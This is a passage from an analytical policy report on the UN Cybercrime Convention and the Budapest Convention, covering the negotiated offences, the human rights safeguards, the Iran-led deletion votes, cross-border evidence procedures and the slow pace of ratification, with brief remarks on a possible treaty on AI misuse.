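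Defenders of the wording can reply that the treaty does not force any state to prosecute researchers. Each party can require dishonest intent, and article 21 leaves legal defences to domestic law. They can also point out that if the treaty made the intent requirement compulsory, prosecutors would have to prove why an intruder broke in, and many intruders would claim to be researchers. Russia's 2021 draft shows a similar difficulty. It punished unauthorised access only if the intruder blocked, changed, destroyed or copied information, so the researcher at the clinic would probably have escaped punishment. EU Cyber Direct criticised the provision because a spy who read confidential files without copying them would have escaped punishment too.

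The researchers are right, though, that the text leaves their protection up to each country, and someone who tests a foreign website may not know which country's law applies. Neither treaty requires parties to exempt people who test in good faith, do no damage and promptly report what they find. Such a rule would have protected researchers without helping spies. People who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour would have the same problem if their work involved getting round a company's access controls.

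### What the accepted offences have in common

Every state in the UN talks accepted the cyber-dependent offences, according to Bannelier, and every state agreed that the treaty should cover child sexual abuse material. Even Russia, in its hostile statement of July 2024, noted that delegations had needed little persuading to cover that material. Fraud also stayed in the draft through each round of cuts.

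These offences mostly describe acts against another person's computer, money or body. A court can establish what happened without deciding whether the defendant's opinions are acceptable. Most states already had similar laws, and the Budapest Convention supplied wording for eight of the offences. Existing wording was helpful but not essential, since negotiators also included offences covering grooming and intimate images, which have no counterpart in the Budapest Convention.

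The rejected offences failed for at least two reasons. Extremism, subversion and false information have no agreed meaning, and the government bringing the case may also be the supposed victim. Nearly every government already punishes drug and weapons trafficking, but opponents argued that other laws and treaties covered it and that using a computer did not change the crime enough to justify a separate offence. A drafter therefore has to show that states mean the same thing by an offence and that existing law leaves a gap.

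States also reached agreement by leaving room for national differences. Of the eleven offences in the UN treaty, seven let a party add a condition that narrows the crime, such as serious harm or dishonest intent, and an eighth, on hacking tools, allows a reservation. This made the list easier to accept, but the same act can be a crime under one party's law and legal under another's. Even broad agreement on a category of crime does not guarantee that every state will commit to it. Qatar, for example, excluded articles 14 to 16.

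For AI misuse, this favours offences that build on fraud, hacking and sexual abuse images, where states would mainly need to close gaps such as the one for deepfakes. An offence of spreading AI-generated disinformation would meet the same objections as China's article on false information. The AI offences that states proposed in 2026 must likewise have a shared meaning and fill a real gap in the law. Limits on dangerous capabilities would be harder to draft, because states have no equivalent of the Budapest Convention to copy from and have yet to agree on which capabilities are dangerous.

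## Writing human rights safeguards that states will accept

Both cybercrime conventions oblige each party to let its police search computers, intercept messages as people send them, and order companies to keep and hand over data. Safeguards limit these powers. They might require the police to convince a judge before reading someone's email, and they let a government refuse to help another government that seems to be using a criminal case to persecute someone.

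The investigative powers reach much further than the list of offences. Under article 23 of the UN text, as published by the Council of the European Union, they apply to the treaty's eleven offences, to any other crime committed using a computer system, and to collecting electronic evidence of any crime. Article 14 of the older treaty, the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime (Convention)* (2001), covers the same three categories. Negotiators kept extremism off the UN list of offences, for example, but a government that punishes extremism under its own law can still use these powers to investigate it.

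### What the UN text requires

The first paragraph of Article 6, the general human rights article, says that parties "shall ensure" they carry out the treaty consistently with their obligations under international human rights law. This is mandatory, but it covers only obligations a state already has, so a state that has joined few human rights treaties promises less. Global Partners Digital, a London-based digital rights group, wanted the article to list principles such as legality, necessity and oversight. It opposed a proposal by Mexico, Costa Rica and Peru to mention regional human rights agreements, because some of those might set lower standards. The final article contains neither the list nor the regional reference.

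Under the second paragraph, nothing in the convention permits the "suppression of human rights or fundamental freedoms", including freedom of expression and peaceful assembly. The chair of the talks added it in an updated draft in May 2024. UNODC's *Explanatory notes on the Updated draft text of the convention* (2024), which the chair prepared, explains that several delegations were worried about the wide range of conduct that might count as a "serious crime". The UN convention on organised crime defines the term in the same way, but applies only if the crime crosses borders and involves an organised group seeking a financial or other material benefit, which leaves out most political and moral offences. The cybercrime treaty has no such conditions, so the chair wanted the new paragraph to exclude conduct that countries judge very differently.

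The Budapest Convention has no equivalent article. Its preamble calls for a "proper balance" between law enforcement and human rights, but a preamble only helps readers interpret a treaty. The UN text is stronger on this point, and it also obliges parties to give defendants a fair trial (article 21), an obligation the Budapest Convention does not spell out.

Article 24 sets conditions on domestic police powers and closely follows Budapest's article 15. Both articles require each party's law to protect human rights and respect proportionality, which roughly means that the police should not intrude more than the case justifies. Both also list specific protections, such as independent review and time limits on each measure. But parties must provide these only "as appropriate", so neither treaty always requires a judge's approval, even for intercepting messages. The UN text weakens the list slightly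 further by making it subject to domestic law.

In other ways, article 24 improves on the older text. It adds the right to an effective remedy and explicitly applies the safeguards when a state uses its powers to help another. But it names no treaty, while Budapest's article names the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN's covenant on civil and political rights. Members of the Council of Europe also answer to the European Court of Human Rights, where a person can challenge surveillance. Many signatories of the UN cybercrime treaty answer to no such court, and article 24 specifies that "independent review" means review within the country. The chair told delegates that the article created no international supervision, according to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *(1st meeting) Reconvened concluding session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024).

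Article 40 gives a state several grounds for refusing to help another:

- The conduct is not a crime under its own law. Lawyers call the condition that both countries punish the conduct "dual criminality".
- Helping would probably harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.
- Its own law would forbid the same step in a similar case at home, or granting the request would conflict with its rules on legal assistance.
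- It has "substantial grounds for believing" that the other state wants to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, race, sex or certain other characteristics, or that helping would harm the person's position for such a reason.

A state may refuse on these grounds but does not have to, and it must give reasons if it does. The last ground, persecution (paragraph 22), copies a clause on extradition. The chair extended it to evidence requests to balance intrusive forms of help that earlier UN crime treaties do not provide for, such as intercepting messages for another country. The Budapest Convention has no persecution clause, but it lets a party refuse if it considers the offence political, a ground that the UN text omits. If two states already have a legal assistance treaty with each other, its rules normally replace most of article 40, possibly including the grounds for refusal.

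Article 36 covers data protection. A state need not send personal data if doing so would break its own data protection law, and it may attach conditions instead of refusing. The receiving state must give the data "effective and appropriate safeguards", though its own law largely determines what those are. That state must also get permission before passing the data to a third country. Privacy International's *Comments on the updated draft text of the UN Cybercrime Convention* (2024) faulted the draft for not spelling out data protection principles, and the final text does not either. The Budapest Convention mentions data protection only in its preamble, although its 2022 protocol on electronic evidence has a long article on it. The protocol's preamble, reprinted in the UK Government's *Second Additional Protocol* (2022), names the African and American human rights treaties alongside the European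 one.

### The votes of August 2024

The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC, 2024) reported from the talks that Iran was already objecting to the articles on human rights and safeguards in January 2024. Iran objected again on 8 August, when the chair proposed that the committee approve the treaty by consensus. The chair then announced that the committee had exhausted every effort to agree, and Iran asked for seven recorded votes on deleting parts of the text, one of them jointly with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) gives the vote counts.

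| Passage Iran wanted to delete | For deletion | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2), on suppressing human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| "Without right" in article 14, on child sexual abuse material | 44 | 98 | 11 |
| Article 14(3), which lets states limit the offence to, for example, images of existing people | 51 | 94 | 10 |
| "Without right" in article 16, on intimate images | 38 | 99 | 13 |
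| Article 16(3), on intimate images of people under 18 who have reached the age of consent | 34 | 99 | 19 |
| Article 24, on safeguards for police powers | 11 | 110 | 30 |
| Article 40(22), on refusing to help with persecution | 25 | 109 | 17 |

Propp and Kennedy-Mayo report that about twenty states sided with Iran, which fits two of these votes, but support ranged from 11 to 51 states. It was highest on the passages about sexual images, where Iran argued that it was protecting children. In its *Explanation of Position* (2024), Iran said that "unreal" images of child abuse do as much harm as real ones and that the treaty should allow no exceptions. The chair had defended the words "without right", arguing that police officers, doctors and artists may have legitimate reasons to handle such material.

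Fewer states supported deleting the general safeguards. Ten voted to delete article 6(2), article 24 and the persecution clause, article 40(22): Egypt, Iran, Jordan, Mauritania, Nicaragua, Niger, Russia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela. Another 22 voted to delete at least one of the three. China voted to delete the persecution clause, abstained on article 6(2) and cast no vote on article 24. India voted to delete the persecution clause and article 6(2), but to keep article 24. South Africa, which had co-sponsored Russia's 2019 resolution to start the talks, voted to keep all three.

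Opponents objected more to provisions for refusing other states' requests than to limits on their own police. Egypt had made a joint statement during the session on behalf of 31 states, including itself, and Palestine. A delegate who supported it complained, in a Digital Watch transcript, that some human rights provisions were "essentially a legalized form" of refusing to cooperate. Of those 31 states, 18 voted to delete the persecution clause but only seven voted to delete article 24, which contains the domestic safeguards. Such safeguards do little to restrict a government if their meaning depends on its own law, while a persecution clause might stop it from getting evidence it wants.

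Iran argued that the UN conventions on organised crime and corruption contain no human rights provisions, and that adding them to the cybercrime treaty would duplicate human rights treaties and politicise police work. Its description of the older conventions is close to accurate, although both let a state refuse to extradite someone who would face persecution. They are a weaker precedent for leaving such provisions out of the cybercrime treaty, because they did not provide for the same surveillance on another state's behalf.

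A large majority, including many African, Asian and Latin American states, voted against removing the safeguards, but the results do not show that a similar majority wanted stronger ones. Nobody put a stronger text to a vote, and some delegations may have voted against Iran mainly to protect a deal that had taken years to reach. The committee's rules also favoured the safeguards, because deleting a passage required a two-thirds majority. If keeping each passage had required two-thirds instead, article 14(3) would have narrowly failed, with 65%.

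After the votes, the committee approved the whole text without a vote. Costa Rica's delegate called it "not perfect but possible", according to Digital Watch. Iran accepted the outcome but kept its objections and said it would interpret the treaty in line with its domestic law and religious values.

### The argument over misuse

Critics of the treaty mostly accept that it contains safeguards, but object that these are not compulsory, as the police powers are. The Electronic Frontier Foundation points out that the chapter on police powers mostly uses the word "shall", while each state decides how to apply the protections. This is a fair description of the list in article 24, but it understates the article's first paragraph, which obliges every party to protect human rights and respect proportionality.

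The UN human rights office asked for explicit references to human rights treaties and for a clause saying the convention did not reduce states' existing obligations. Negotiators rejected the references, and article 6 only partly meets the other request. The office had slightly more success with the preamble. In edits that UNODC posted, the office proposed wording against "arbitrary" as well as unlawful interference with privacy, and the final text includes the word. The office also wanted the text to "stress" the right to privacy, but it only "acknowledges" that right.

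Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime* describes an unlikely coalition of technology companies and human rights groups. Both feared that governments would disguise repression as ordinary police work and use the treaty against dissidents, security researchers and the companies' own staff. A dozen human rights organisations asked states not to sign, and most companies stayed away from the signing ceremony in Hanoi.

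In *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Anjum (2026) base their case on particular countries. They write for the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and rights groups. In Southeast Asia, they say, governments target journalists and sometimes help one another to intimidate or extradite exiled dissidents. They fear that a UN treaty will give such help a formal framework and make it look respectable. They also cite laws in Vietnam, Malaysia and Pakistan that are broad enough to cover ordinary criticism. Article 40(8) lets a state refuse assistance for lack of dual criminality, so they are wrong to say that the treaty has no provision on it. A better objection is that the treaty does not require states to insist on dual criminality.

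The fullest reply is *In Defense of the UN Cybercrime Convention* by Burrows (2025), a retired US Justice Department official who helped negotiate the treaty. Burrows argues that a state can always refuse an abusive request. He adds that the full range of cooperation applies only to the eleven listed offences, and for other serious crimes the treaty covers only electronic evidence. A state that wanted to interview a witness or obtain bank records in such a case would need another legal basis. Burrows also notes that the Budapest Convention, which critics often present as the better model, lets parties share electronic evidence of any crime, however light the penalty.

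Burrows argues from experience that the United States already has about 190 treaty relationships for legal assistance through the UN conventions on drugs, organised crime and corruption, and more than 70 separate legal assistance treaties or agreements, including with Russia and China. Treaty links to repressive governments are therefore not new, and they have not forced the United States to grant every request.

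This is good evidence about a country with experienced lawyers and a strong interest in checking requests, but weaker evidence about smaller or less careful governments. Burrows gives no figures on how often states have misused the older treaties or refused requests under them. Those treaties also cover narrower subjects. The comparison with Budapest is more informative, though Budapest's members screen newcomers, while the UN convention is open to every state.

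Burrows also claims too much for the text in places, as when he writes that states must deny requests that would lead to the suppression of human rights. Article 6(2) governs how to interpret the treaty, and the persecution clause permits refusal but does not require it. A lawyer could argue that article 6(1) forbids a state to help with persecution, but the treaty does not say so directly. Burrows concedes that no treaty can guarantee that states will respect human rights, and he relies on the future Conference of the States Parties to criticise abuse.

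### A request for a journalist's data

Suppose a journalist publishes leaked documents about a minister's finances. Her government charges her with spreading false information, which carries a maximum sentence of four years. She uses an email service in another country, and the government wants her messages so that it can find her source.

The charge is not one of the treaty's offences, but its maximum sentence of four years is just long enough to make it a "serious crime". The definition does not say whose law sets the sentence, and her government will naturally rely on its own. If the maximum were three years, parliament could raise it to four so that the charge qualified.

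Her government can start by asking the other country to preserve the contents of her account, so that nobody deletes them while her government prepares a full request. Nobody reads her email at this stage. The other country normally cannot refuse on the ground that her conduct would be legal there, unless it requires dual criminality for handing over data and entered a reservation on this point. It can also refuse if it suspects persecution or if helping would harm its essential interests. Otherwise it must have the data kept for at least 60 days, and her government can ask it not to tell her. Burrows overlooks preservation in stating that no state has to help unless both countries punish the conduct.

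To obtain the messages, her government has to make a full request that summarises the facts. What happens next depends mostly on the other country:

- **A country that protects the press** and checks requests carefully can refuse because publishing the story is not a crime there, or because it believes the charge is political. The defenders of the treaty are right about this case.
- **A friendly government with a similar law** can hand over the messages. Both countries punish the conduct, and the persecution clause does not force anyone to refuse. The journalist may never learn of the request, and no international body has to approve it. But the two governments might well have cooperated without the treaty, so it adds less than critics sometimes imply, apart from making the exchange look more legitimate.
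- **An overworked office in a democracy** may miss the problem, especially if her government charges her with hacking to obtain the documents. Hacking is a crime in both countries, so the office would have to notice that the charge was a pretext.

The treaty probably increases the risk most in the last case. A right to refuse protects people only if officials have the time and knowledge to recognise when to use it. Under the treaty, those officials would receive requests from many more countries, including some whose courts and politics they hardly know.

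The Budapest Convention would cover the same request even if the maximum sentence were one year. It would let the other country refuse because the offence was political. Her main advantage under Budapest would be that its parties had screened her government before letting it join.

### What survived and what it cost

Every passage that Iran challenged stayed in the treaty word for word. The treaty requires states to respect human rights and to keep police powers proportionate. More specific protections, such as approval by a judge, depend on national law, and states may refuse to help with persecution but don't have to. No court or outside body reviews individual requests under the treaty.

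In return, states that cared mainly about evidence got most of what they wanted. Walker and Oliveira (2024) conclude in *The final call* that collecting and sharing electronic evidence was many countries' main objective and drove the negotiations. Burrows agrees that consensus was impossible without provisions for this. Several delegations first wanted to limit legal assistance to the listed offences, but most insisted on including other serious crimes. Some delegates said that a prosecutor in a murder case would not understand why the treaty couldn't be used to obtain the victim's emails.

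The chair also linked the safeguards to another concession. Several states wanted the treaty to enter into force only after 60 ratifications, while others wanted 40 or even 30. When presenting the draft, the chair asked those who favoured a higher number to accept 40, given the new wording on scope and human rights.

Even so, the bargain did not satisfy some of the states that had pushed hardest for safeguards. Just Security names Canada, Mexico and New Zealand as the leading advocates of these protections. Iran signed the treaty in Hanoi, but Canada and New Zealand did not.

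A treaty on AI misuse would raise the same problem with records of what people ask an AI model, which can reveal as much as their email. Article 27 of the UN convention already requires parties to be able to order anyone on their territory, including a company, to hand over stored data. Limiting evidence-sharing to a short list of offences would probably protect users more than refining the grounds for refusal. But broad access to evidence attracted many governments to the UN convention, so a narrower AI treaty would have to offer them something else.

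## Sharing evidence across borders

Police use the evidence provisions of a cybercrime treaty more than its list of offences, because almost any crime now leaves traces on a phone or in an online account. Agence Europe's *Electronic evidence an essential element in criminal investigations* (2024) cites EU Council figures showing that 85% of investigations need electronic evidence. More than half include a request for such evidence from another country, according to *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges* by Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together.

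The company holding electronic evidence is often American. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) counts 303,289 requests that EU authorities sent to eight online companies in 2024, about three and a half times as many as in 2018. Seven of the eight companies are American, and Google and Meta received 82% of the requests. AI companies' records are starting to matter too. Of the EU police officers surveyed for the report, 8% named AI platforms among the services most relevant to their cases in 2024, up from none the year before.

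Governments guard this evidence because one state's police have no authority on another state's territory. If foreign police could directly order a company in California to hand over someone's messages, American judges could not check the order and American privacy law would no longer protect the account. The company might also have to choose between obeying the order and obeying American law, which generally bars companies from giving the contents of messages to foreign police without an American court's approval.

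### From freezing data to handing it over

The procedure depends partly on what type of data the police want. Subscriber information identifies the account holder, for instance by name, phone number or means of payment. Traffic data records which accounts or devices were in contact, and when. Content is what people wrote or sent. The rules are usually stricter for data that reveals more. Police sought subscriber information most often, according to *The mutual legal assistance provisions of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2014), by the Cybercrime Convention Committee, where the parties to that treaty meet.

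Preservation normally comes first, because a user or a company can delete data within seconds. Article 29 of the Budapest Convention and article 42 of the UN convention let one state ask another to have data preserved before making a full request for it. If the records show that a company in a third country also carried the message, the state that received the request must quickly disclose enough traffic data to identify that company.

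Preservation orders cannot recover data that has already been deleted. In a Europol and Eurojust survey of EU judges and prosecutors, 41% had requested data in 2024 that no longer existed by the time they asked. Neither treaty obliges companies to store everyone's data in case the police need it later. The requested state also needs a law that lets it order preservation, and many states have none. By the end of 2025 only 54% of states had specific powers for electronic evidence broadly in place, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

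**The round-the-clock contact network** carries urgent requests. Each party to either treaty must name a contact point that is available at any hour, gives technical advice and gets data preserved. In November 2025 the Cybercrime Convention Committee noted that every Budapest party had a contact point and that police were using the network more. The contact point usually cannot release the data, so a preservation request keeps it from being lost while a slower procedure for obtaining it goes ahead.

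**Mutual legal assistance** is that procedure, in which one state formally asks another to gather evidence and hand it over. It involves many people:

1. A prosecutor writes a request that sets out the facts, the offence and the data needed, and often has it translated.
2. The prosecutor's justice ministry, or another central authority, sends it to its counterpart abroad.
3. The counterpart checks it against its own law and the treaty's grounds for refusal.
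4. A local prosecutor obtains whatever order the local law requires and serves it on the company.
5. The data travels back through the same offices.

Parties to the Budapest Convention must help one another "to the widest extent possible". Both treaties call for faster handling if data is at particular risk of loss, but neither sets a deadline in days. *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, the Australian law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis' summary of the 2014 review, gives response times of 6 to 24 months. Delay is still the main complaint. In the SIRIUS survey, 73% of EU judicial respondents listed it among their three main problems with requests to countries outside the EU.

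One office in Washington, the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, handles much of this work. It decided in 2013 that it had to reform how it handled incoming requests, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021). The audit describes the problem as a critical vulnerability to national security.

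Police therefore avoid the formal route when they can. The Cybercrime Convention Committee found that informal exchanges between police forces were 10 to 50 times as common as formal requests. But courts in many countries do not accept information from these exchanges as evidence, so an officer may learn who the suspect is without being able to prove it. The committee also found that investigators often gave up.

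**Direct requests to companies** bypass the foreign government. An officer fills in a form on the company's website, and the company decides whether to answer. American law allows companies to release subscriber and traffic data this way. In the SIRIUS surveys, 57% of EU police respondents said they used direct requests most, while 14% named mutual legal assistance. Judges and prosecutors, who need evidence that will stand up in court, still relied mainly on formal channels. The surveys were voluntary and drew 197 police and 63 judicial responses from the EU, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between the two groups.

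EU authorities' requests to the eight companies succeeded 76% of the time in 2024, the highest rate since the series began. Still, the arrangement depends on each company's policy and on national law. Fourteen of the 27 EU states let their authorities collect data this way, four do not, and nine have no clear rule.

Article 18 of the Budapest Convention and article 27 of the UN convention require each state to be able to order any provider "offering its services" on its territory to hand over subscriber information. These orders are hard to enforce abroad because a company with no staff or property in the country can ignore them at little risk.

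The table adds the Second Additional Protocol, a supplementary treaty to the Budapest Convention that is not yet in force.

| Tool | Budapest Convention | Second Additional Protocol | UN Cybercrime Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having data preserved abroad | Article 29 | None | Article 42 |
| Round-the-clock contacts | Article 35 | Article 9 lets them obtain data in emergencies | Article 41 |
| Obtaining stored data through the other government | Articles 25, 27 and 31 | Article 8, a faster route for subscriber and traffic data | Articles 40 and 44 |
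| Orders to providers offering services locally | Article 18 | None | Article 27 |
| Orders sent directly to a company in another party | None | Article 7, for subscriber information | None |
| Access to data abroad by consent | Article 32(b) | None | None |

### Article 32(b) and Russia's objection

Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention, in the last row of the table, caused more argument than any other provision listed there. It lets police in one member country open or receive data stored in another without asking the other country's government, if they get the "lawful and voluntary consent" of someone with lawful authority to disclose the data.

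Suppose a fraud victim in Spain wants to show the police her emails, which her provider stores in Finland. Under the article, she can log in at the police station and let officers copy the messages, and nobody has to ask or notify Finland. Without the article, Spain might need mutual legal assistance to read the emails, even with her consent.

According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters discussed at length when a state might collect data abroad on its own, but could not agree on a general rule. They settled for two situations that everyone accepted: when the data is open to the public, and when it is disclosed by consent.

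Russia objected that even this breached sovereignty, because foreign police could obtain data from a country without its government's permission or knowledge. India shares this concern, according to EU Cyber Direct, which describes the article as giving intelligence agencies access to data across borders.

The article is narrower than that description suggests. It is part of a treaty on criminal investigations, requires consent, and applies only to data stored in another country that has joined the treaty. Russia never joined, so the article has never authorised anyone to take data from a server in Russia. Russia objected to a rule that it would have had to accept if it joined.

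The objection still has some substance, because the article does not define who has the authority to consent, and a suspect in a police cell may not consent very freely. The state where the data is stored cannot check either point, because nobody has to notify it. In 2014 the parties addressed part of this by adopting guidance that a service provider will normally be unable to consent on behalf of its users. That rules out the reading that would worry governments most, in which foreign police could take everything in an account with only the provider's agreement.

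Judges and prosecutors make little use of the article. In the SIRIUS survey, only 8% of those in the EU and 14% of those elsewhere named it among their main ways of obtaining data from foreign companies in 2024. The UN convention has no equivalent, as Russia and India wanted, and investigators have apparently not lost much as a result. Leaving the article out of the Budapest Convention might not have persuaded Russia to join, since Russia wanted a different kind of treaty. But it would have removed one of the main arguments against joining.

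### The Second Additional Protocol

The Budapest parties knew that mutual legal assistance was too slow and that direct requests had a weak legal basis. In 2017 they began negotiating a protocol to deal with both problems, and it opened for signature on 12 May 2022. Its main additions are:

- Police or prosecutors in one party can send an order for subscriber information directly to a company in another (article 7). The company's home state must remove legal obstacles to answering. A party can require companies or foreign authorities to notify it of these orders, or can opt out of the article.
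- A state can send an order for subscriber or traffic data to another government, which must make the company comply (article 8).
- If someone's life or safety is in imminent danger, the contact points can obtain stored data, including content, without a formal request for legal assistance (article 9).
- Police can ask the companies that register internet domain names who owns a website (article 6), and states can hear witnesses by video and form joint investigation teams (articles 11 and 12).

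The protocol gives no new power to send orders for the contents of messages directly to foreign companies.

The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* needs five ratifications to enter into force. By mid-November 2026 it had 52 signatories but only four ratifications, from Serbia and Japan in 2023 and Costa Rica and Hungary in 2026. The Budapest Convention also needed five, and it entered into force in under three years. The protocol has already taken four and a half. The foreword to a July 2026 report by Europol and Eurojust referred to the protocol's expected introduction that August, but no fifth state ratified it. Even if one did so in December 2026, the protocol would not take effect until 1 April 2027, because it requires a waiting period of at least three months.

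Part of the delay is legal, because article 8 requires states to give foreign orders legal force on their own territory, and many legal systems have no procedure for this. In November 2025 the Cybercrime Convention Committee was still asking parties which laws they intended to change and which authorities would issue and receive the orders. The practical arrangements were also late. The committee endorsed standard forms only in June 2026, when it also discussed a proposed project on verifying orders. A company that receives an order from an unfamiliar police force needs a way to tell whether it is genuine.

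States also have little reason to hurry. The United States signed on the opening day but has not ratified. A state that ratifies now would therefore gain no new access to American companies, yet it would have to let foreign authorities send orders to its own. EU governments were also preparing for a stricter EU law on the same subject, which probably occupied many of the same officials. These explanations are partly guesswork, since governments seldom say why they have not ratified a treaty.

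States are still working to implement the protocol, though slowly. CADE reports that between 30 and 40 countries have been changing their laws in line with it, and 13 EU states said in the SIRIUS survey that their law already allows orders like those in article 7. But no state signed between November 2025 and mid-November 2026, and 32 of the 84 Budapest parties have not signed.

### One request by three routes

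Police in Costa Rica are investigating a man who took deposits on holiday flats that did not exist. Their only lead is his email address, and the provider is an American company. They need the account holder's name, phone number and payment details.

Costa Rica and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention. On 1 March the Costa Rican contact point asks its American counterpart to have the company preserve the data, and the company does so. The police may also ask the company directly for the data, which could be quick, but in this case the company declines.

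Under **ordinary mutual legal assistance**, Costa Rica sends its formal request the same day. The Office of International Affairs reviews it, someone serves an order on the company, and the details come back through the two governments. This takes 6 to 24 months, so the police would learn the name between September and the March after next. The company must keep the data until the United States decides on the request, so the evidence should survive, but by then the man may have moved on and spent the money. If the details turn out to be false, the police may have to start again with a request to his bank or phone company.

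If the Second Additional Protocol were in force and the United States had ratified it, the Costa Rican police could send an order straight to the company on 1 March. The protocol's text, published by the UK Government, normally gives the company 30 days to respond, so a cooperative company could provide the name in March. If the company refused or did not reply, Costa Rica could not fine it, but could send an order to the American authorities under article 8. They would have to make reasonable efforts to serve the order on the company within 45 days, and the company would then have up to 20 days to answer. If each step took the full time and Costa Rica sent the papers on without delay, the police would have the name in early June, after about 95 days.

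Nobody has yet applied the text that sets these time limits, so they are less reliable than the record for mutual legal assistance. "Reasonable efforts" leaves room for delay, an incomplete order would not start the 45 days, and the United States could still refuse or opt out of article 7. Even so, a procedure with time limits would probably be much faster than one without them.

The **UN Cybercrime Convention** would do little to speed up the request. Online fraud is one of its offences, so Costa Rica could use the treaty's full range of cooperation if it and the United States both joined. But the request would again go from one central authority to another, with the same office in Washington handling it, and the treaty requires only that the receiving state act as soon as possible. The treaty is not in force, so there are no figures for delay, but 6 to 24 months is a sensible assumption.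 Costa Rica cannot use this route now because the United States has not even signed the treaty.

A prosecutor in Germany would now have a much better option, because since August 2026 EU rules have let authorities send binding orders for evidence to a company's representative in another EU country. The company has 10 days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *The EU's e-Evidence Package Takes Effect Today*. Companies that offer services in the EU, including American ones, must have an office or a legal representative there to receive these orders. The EU could impose this without American consent because few large companies would give up the EU market. Costa Rica has no comparable leverage, so it depends much more on a treaty.

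### Evidence of any "serious crime"

Article 35 of the UN convention covers sharing electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which article 2 defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, as well as the eleven offences. Police investigating a stabbing, for example, could use the treaty to ask another country for the suspect's messages.

The threshold depends on the maximum sentence in the statute, not on how serious the case is. Theft carries up to seven years in England, so stealing a bicycle would qualify. Countries with harsh laws can therefore use the treaty for more kinds of crime than lenient ones. If one country punishes stalking with up to five years and its neighbour with up to three, only the first can use the treaty to request a stalker's messages from abroad, although victims in both countries need the same help.

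The Budapest Convention doesn't require a crime to reach a threshold of seriousness before states can request evidence, and its parties have made requests for a wide range of crimes. In the 2014 review, nearly all of them mentioned requests in fraud and other financial cases, and many mentioned murder, trafficking or child abuse. But authorities in the Philippines, Portugal, Slovakia and Turkey also mentioned defamation cases, and those in Bosnia and Serbia mentioned xenophobia and hate speech. A four-year threshold would exclude such requests wherever the crime's maximum sentence is less than four years. The review's summary does not show how many of these requests were made or whether other states granted them.

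The four-year sentence threshold therefore does limit which crimes states may share evidence for, but only crudely. Negotiators could have listed those crimes instead, but they had already found it very hard to agree on which offences to include in the treaty. The threshold let them avoid another such argument by leaving the answer to each country's criminal code.

### If the United States stays out

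Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, confirmed in December that the United States had still not signed the convention. If it never joins, the treaty will give no party a right to evidence from the country investigators most often need it from.

The loss will vary by country. Parties to the Budapest Convention, such as Britain and Brazil, can keep using it to send requests to the United States. Viet Nam, which has ratified the UN convention but does not belong to Budapest, would have to rely on American goodwill or on older treaties that cover only certain crimes. Burrows points out that American law allows the government to help even without a treaty, so it might still agree to a request, but Viet Nam could not require it to.

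The treaty would still have some use without the United States, because companies elsewhere hold evidence too. If China ratifies, other parties will be able to use the treaty to request data held by Chinese companies, which the Budapest Convention has never let them do. The treaty could also help neighbouring countries that have no agreement with each other, for example when a fraudster uses a phone company across the border.

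The United States can choose which countries to offer access to data held by American companies. Under a 2018 law, the CLOUD Act, it has made agreements with Britain and Australia that let their authorities send orders directly to these companies, even for the contents of messages. This gives close allies faster access than the UN treaty would, and it reduces the United States' incentive to accept a general duty towards every country that joins the treaty.

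But staying out of the treaty does not fully protect American companies from it. Under article 27, a party could order an American company's local office to produce data, and staff might face penalties if the company refused. As a non-party, the United States would have no vote in the Conference of the States Parties, where members will discuss how governments use these powers.

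## Bringing the treaty into force and setting up its institutions

The General Assembly adopted the UN Cybercrime Convention in December 2024. This settled the text, but governments still had to sign the treaty, ratify it and agree on how its institutions would operate. Two years later, just under half had signed, very few had ratified, and governments were deadlocked over the institutions.

In early December 2026, Propp counted 96 signatories (95 states and the European Union) and three of the 40 ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force. Switzerland will probably sign next, since its government has decided to do so, according to *Швейцария готова присоединиться к Конвенции ООН против преступности* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ.

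The Dutch government's treaty database lists 72 signatures from the Hanoi ceremony in October 2025 and 24 since, 13 of them in four days of September 2026. Qatar ratified in February 2026, and Azerbaijan and Viet Nam followed in April. Since then another 21 states have signed and none has ratified.

### How long comparable treaties took

A treaty usually has a waiting period between the last ratification it needs and its entry into force, so the date of entry makes governments look slower to ratify than they were. The wait is 90 days for the UN crime treaties. The organised crime convention entered into force on 29 September 2003, so its 40th ratification came on about 1 July. The Budapest Convention received the last of the five ratifications it needed in March 2004, then had to wait three months and until the start of the next month.

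| | Ratifications needed | Opened for signature | Number reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN organised crime convention | 40 | December 2000 | July 2003 | About 31 months |
| UN corruption convention | 30 | December 2003 | September 2005 | About 21 months |
| Budapest Convention | 5 | November 2001 | March 2004 | About 28 months |
| UN Cybercrime Convention | 40 | October 2025 | Not yet | 3 ratifications after 13 months |

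To match the organised crime convention's timeline, the cybercrime convention would need 37 more ratifications by May 2028, or more than two a month. The two older UN treaties averaged 1.3 and 1.4 a month. If ratifications came at either of those rates from now on, the cybercrime convention would enter into force between May and July 2029.

At the rate of ratification so far, the treaty would not enter into force until about 2040. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because parliaments often need a year or two to approve a treaty, and many may finish at around the same time. But no state has ratified the treaty since April, so there is little reason to expect it to enter into force before 2029.

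### What a low or high threshold buys

Negotiators choose the number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force, and for the cybercrime treaty they chose it late. The article on entry into force was still in informal talks on 31 July 2024, eight days before the committee approved the treaty, according to Digital Watch's *(6th meeting) Reconvened concluding session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024).

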